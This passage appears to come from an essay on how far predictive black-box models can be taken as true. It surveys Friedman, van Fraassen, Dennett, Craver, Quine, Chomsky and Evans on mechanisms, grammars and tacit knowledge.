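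Friedman partly accepted this. Another of his examples is the hypothesis that the leaves of a tree are arranged as if each one had deliberately sought the most sunlight. The hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves are generally denser on the south side. He still preferred the explanation that sunlight helps leaves to grow, because it belongs to a more general theory that has passed more tests. So he valued knowing a mechanism, as a source of further predictions.

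### Van Fraassen's limit on belief

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen took a stricter view of what a useful theory has to get right. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argued that a theory should be read literally, as a description that is either true or false. But a scientist who accepts it has to believe only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true, including things nobody has yet observed. The scientist can remain agnostic about the rest. Something is observable if a person in the right place could perceive it without instruments. Jupiter's moons are observable because an astronaut could see them up close, but electrons are not.

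One of van Fraassen's arguments applies directly to black boxes. Scientists can choose only from explanations that somebody has thought of. The true one may not be among them, so the explanation they choose may be only the best of a bad lot.

Realists reply that it would be a miracle if false theories predicted so well. Van Fraassen answered that scientists discard the theories that fail, so the survivors' success is no more surprising than the fact that living mice run from cats. Friedman made the same kind of argument about firms, and von Glasersfeld about ideas. But selection explains only why the surviving theories have worked so far, not why a theory selected for predicting one kind of thing should also predict something quite different.

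The line between observable and unobservable things is also hard to defend. People see through windows, spectacles, magnifying glasses and microscopes, and there is no obvious point at which seeing becomes inferring. The transistors in the games chip that Jonas and Kording studied are too small to see without a microscope. On van Fraassen's view, someone could accept everything engineers know about the chip without believing that it contains transistors.

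The three views respond differently when someone proposes that the lamp box contains a three-place wheel, then opens it and finds a six-place one. Friedman could keep using the model to predict the lamp. Van Fraassen would have to reject it, because a wheel is something people can see and the model is wrong about this one. Von Glasersfeld would say that the model no longer fits the observer's experience and would not help someone repair the box. He would add that its replacement also only fits experience.

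### Dennett's real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a model can be true without naming hidden parts. An opponent could predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits or its program, but it is usually much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a sensible move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that any system whose behaviour it reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires, even if no separate item inside the system corresponds to each of them.

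To show what would be lost without this stance, he imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They could predict how a stockbroker's lips and fingers would move as he ordered 500 shares. But if they didn't know what an order was, they would miss that many quite different movements would have had the same effect on the market.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed that data contain a real pattern if they can be described more briefly than by a complete list. For 3,000 presses of the lamp box, a complete list needs 3,000 binary digits, one for each press. The rule about multiples of three is far shorter. Suppose a loose wire made the lamp depart from the rule on 30 presses. Twelve binary digits can identify any press up to 4,096, so listing the exceptions would add 360 digits to the rule, and the total would still be much less than 3,000. The pattern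 is a fact about the lamp, whether the box contains a three-place wheel, a six-place wheel or a stored count.

Critics thought Dennett's test made beliefs too easy to have. Block's conversation machine, which looks up every reply in a table, would show the same patterns as a person, so Dennett's view seems to imply that the machine has the same beliefs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that predictions based on beliefs succeed so often most likely because beliefs in the head cause the behaviour.

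Another difficulty is that different descriptions may be equally short. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a set of goals and its exact opposite can both fit a person's behaviour, with descriptions of almost the same length. Dennett avoids the opposite goals by assuming from the start that the person is roughly rational, but that assumption does not come from the data. He accepted that two interpretations of someone might work equally well, and held that there would then be no further fact about which was correct.

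### From a possible mechanism to the actual one

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, distinguishes a how-possibly model, which describes parts that could produce the behaviour, from a how-actually model, which describes the parts that do produce it. His main argument is that an explanation should tell us what would happen if we changed something, which requires knowing the causes. A falling barometer, for example, predicts a storm but does not explain it, because pushing the needle back up would not prevent the storm.

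One of his examples is a famous set of equations for the nerve impulse. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured the currents through the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre. They found that they could describe how easily potassium passed through it by

g = g_max n⁴,

where n is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the voltage and its recent history. The fourth power suggests a mechanism. If potassium can pass only when four particles are in the right place, and each is there with probability n, then all four are there with probability n⁴. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the success of their equations was no evidence for this mechanism. They noted that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

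Biologists later discovered that potassium passes through channels with four similar subunits, each containing a section that responds to voltage. The guess suggested by the equation was close to the truth, but biologists needed evidence about the channels to establish this.

In 2011, David Kaplan and Craver turned the distinction into a general requirement. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or features of the mechanism, and the relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those things. They used this to criticise a well-known model of finger movements. If people move both index fingers from side to side in the same direction, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, their fingers suddenly switch to moving as mirror images. The model describes this with one equation,

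dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ,

where φ is 0 for mirror-image movement and π for wiper movement, and b gets smaller in comparison with a as the fingers speed up. If the fingers are slightly out of the wiper pattern, so that φ = π + ε, the equation becomes approximately

dε/dt = (a − 4b)ε.

The error shrinks if b is greater than a/4 and grows if b is less than a/4, so the wiper pattern breaks down at a definite speed. Near φ = 0, the error always shrinks, so the model predicts that slowing down again will not bring the wiper pattern back. This matches what is observed.

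No variable in the equation stands for a nerve or a muscle, so Kaplan and Craver conclude that it describes the switch very well without explaining it. The philosopher Anthony Chemero and others defend such models as explanations. The equation can be used to predict what would happen under other conditions, for example if someone nudged a finger, and that is much of what Craver wants from an explanation. But it can't be used to predict the effect of injuring a particular nerve.

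### Explanations that leave out the parts

Some philosophers argue that a list of parts may get in the way of an explanation. Hilary Putnam gave the example of a rigid square peg, slightly less than an inch across, and a board with two holes, a square an inch across and a circle an inch in diameter. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one because its diagonal is about 1.4 inches. This explanation is the same whether the peg is wood or steel, and a complete description of the atoms would obscure it.

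Daniel Weiskopf applied similar reasoning to psychology in 2011. He argued that a model can explain how people remember or recognise things by describing what each component does, even if the brain spreads a component's work over many areas and no single part corresponds to it. In the same year, Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver replied that such an account is a sketch of a mechanism with the parts still to be filled in, and that it is wrong if nothing in the brain does what it describes.

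Weiskopf and Craver disagree less than it sounds. A three-state model of the lamp box, with no detail about its parts, is true even of the box with the six-place wheel, and it explains why the lamp comes on at every third press. It cannot explain what the lamp does after one of that wheel's contacts wears out. Weiskopf's kind of model may be enough for understanding a working system, but repairing the system requires Craver's kind.

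### Quine's schoolboys

The longest argument about whether such models are true concerns grammar. To linguists, a grammar is a finite set of rules that generates all the sentences of a language. Speakers can't state most of these rules, so it is not obvious that they know them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares speakers to cyclists, who turn corners in accordance with equations they need not know.

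Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English using different sets of rules. Both sets generate exactly the same sentences, so boys from the two schools end up sounding alike. Each set fits the behaviour of all the boys, and of native English speakers, because it correctly describes what they say. But each set guides only the boys who learned it, because in Quine's sense a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it.

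The linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that speakers know the rules of their grammar, and that linguistic facts follow from "mentally-represented rules" (quoted in Devitt 2003, *Linguistics is not Psychology*). On this view, even if two grammars generate the same sentences, only one of them might be in the speaker's head. Quine asked what evidence could show which one it was.

Suppose that one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Quine saw no use in asking speakers which division is real, because linguists have not yet said what would make a division real. The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested that speakers might recognise a rule as something they had known all along, as a patient in psychoanalysis may recognise a hidden motive. Stephen Stich doubted that speakers would recognise most rules this way, because most are too technical.

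Quine thought people's readiness to make some transformations of a sentence and not others might answer the question. For example, English speakers will happily add "and the fox did so too" to "The dog chased the cat", where "did so" stands for "chased the cat". No such phrase can stand for "the dog chased", which suggests that the main division comes after "dog". However, any complete grammar also has to generate the longer sentence, and a complicated enough rival could generate it while putting the division after "chased". Quine was content to choose the simpler grammar for convenience, without making any claim about what is in people's heads.

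In 1965, Fodor and Thomas Bever tried an experiment that did not depend on which sentences people accept. They played recorded sentences with a click in the middle of a phrase, and listeners tended to report that the click came nearer to the boundary between two main phrases than it really was. Later researchers disputed whether this showed how people hear sentences or only how they guess where a click was.

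### Is psychology a special case?

Chomsky thought Quine was asking for a kind of proof that nobody demands of physicists. In every science, more than one theory fits the evidence. Astronomers inferred what happens inside the sun from the light leaving its surface, and nobody asked them to prove separately that the reactions they described were "physically real". According to The New York Review of Books, Chomsky said that calling psychology a behavioural science is like calling physics a science of meter readings. He meant that psychologists use behaviour as evidence to study the mind. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, counted this return to scientific realism among Chomsky's most significant contributions to psychology.

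Quine was a realist about molecules. In a reply to the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, he wrote that calling molecules "posits" does not mean denying that they are real. Chomsky could fairly ask why rules of grammar should be treated differently.

But the comparison with the sun also supports Quine's argument. Theories about the sun's core predict how many neutrinos, particles that escape directly from the core, will reach the earth, and physicists have detected some of them. Quine's two grammars allow exactly the same sentences by design. A linguist who thinks that only one of them is in the speaker's head has to say what else they make different predictions about.

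Devitt holds that a grammar is a theory of the sentences people produce, not of their minds. Slezak (2007) replies that this repeats the most persistent objection to Chomsky's programme, which Quine and Stich made in 1972.

### What losing a name would show

In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans suggested what two such theories could disagree about. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) sets out his example, a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 sentences. The name *a* refers to John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", so *Fa* means that John is bald. A speaker might know this language in at least three ways:

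- as a list of 100 sentences with their meanings;
- as 21 rules, with one for each name, one for each predicate and one for combining them;
- as 20 rules, with one for each name and one for each predicate, where every predicate's rule includes its own instructions for combining it with a name.

All three give the same meanings to the same sentences, so ordinary conversation would never distinguish them, but how speakers learn or lose parts of the language might. The table shows how many sentences should be affected if each speaker stores the language in one of these ways and nothing else interferes.

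| Event | List | 21 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injury destroys one stored item about John | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| The speaker works out a new name from one sentence | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| The speaker learns from one sentence that combining a name with a predicate now describes the past | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Suppose that after a stroke, a speaker no longer understands the ten sentences about John but still understands all the others. If the speaker had stored the sentences as a list and the stroke had destroyed ten entries at random, the chance that all ten would share a name or a predicate would be about one in 870 billion. The pattern is therefore strong evidence against a stored list with random damage.

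The last row shows how revision can separate 21 rules from 20. Martin Davies added this kind of evidence in a 1987 paper on whether a 5% difference can matter. He also found a weakness in the evidence from loss. A speaker could store a list in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that receive nutrients along the rows and columns. If the supply to John's row failed, the speaker would lose all ten sentences about John and no others. The damage would not be random, because it would follow the nutrient supply. Jonas and Kording's results on Donkey Kong transistors were misleading for a similar reason.

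Davies thought revision was better evidence because the nutrients carry no information about John. If this speaker learned from one sentence that *a* now refers to somebody else, the other nine entries would stay the same. The 2020 essay asks whether someone could change the nutrient story so that it imitates revision too. Nothing seems to rule that out, but each new version would need another coincidence between the nutrient supply and the language.

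Even if the evidence favours the 21 rules, it may not show that the speaker knows them in the usual sense. Evans compared a person with a rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food. A person who believes the food is poisonous can use that belief to protect a family, harm an enemy or build up resistance with small doses, whereas the rat can only avoid the food. Knowledge of grammatical rules is like the rat's, because a speaker can use it only to speak and understand. Evans therefore treated this knowledge as a set of dispositions, one for each rule.

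Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning Be a Philosophical Project?*, objected to this account partly because such patterns might reflect only the forms of words and not their meanings. Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, defended Davies's "mirror constraint", which requires the structure of a theory to match the causal structure of the speaker's ability. Kaplan and Craver's rule for models in neuroscience is much the same. The constraint is a good answer to Quine's question about evidence, but it supports less than Chomsky claimed, because meeting it would show that something in the speaker corresponds to each rule, not that the speaker believes the rules.

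### Boxes that nobody has opened yet

All these positions treat the model of a black box as a hypothesis, which may be either not yet checked or impossible to check. In *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, Nizami (2020) uses "black box" for a system that an engineer can open and "Black Box", with capitals, for one that can never be opened. The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville said that a Black Box has no inside, because it is a concept that observers use to explain behaviour and not a physical object. Nizami objects that some physical system must still produce the behaviour, as the brain produces the mind.

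For computers, lack of access is nearly always temporary or local, because the owner could look up what an outsider has to guess. Large neural networks are hard to understand even with full access, but that is a separate problem.

Economists cannot open up an economy to see how it works, but they can visit firms, read their accounts and interview their managers, as Friedman's opponents wanted to do. Some models, though, contain a "representative household" that stands for millions of different ones. No amount of access would reveal such a household, so that part of the model can only be a summary. By contrast, an economist could check a hypothesis about how one manager decides when to replace an engine by watching him work.

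Minds are the hardest case because a hypothesis about a mind may concern either the brain or the thought. Better instruments could show whether a person's brain compares remembered digits one at a time or all at once. But a researcher looking for the thought "take the smaller digit from the larger" in a recording of a child's brain would first have to use what the child says and does to decide which activity counted as that thought. If the researcher could then use the recording to predict the child's unusual mistakes before the child wrote them down, most psychologists would say the researcher had found the procedure, while von Glasersfeld would call it a model that fits.
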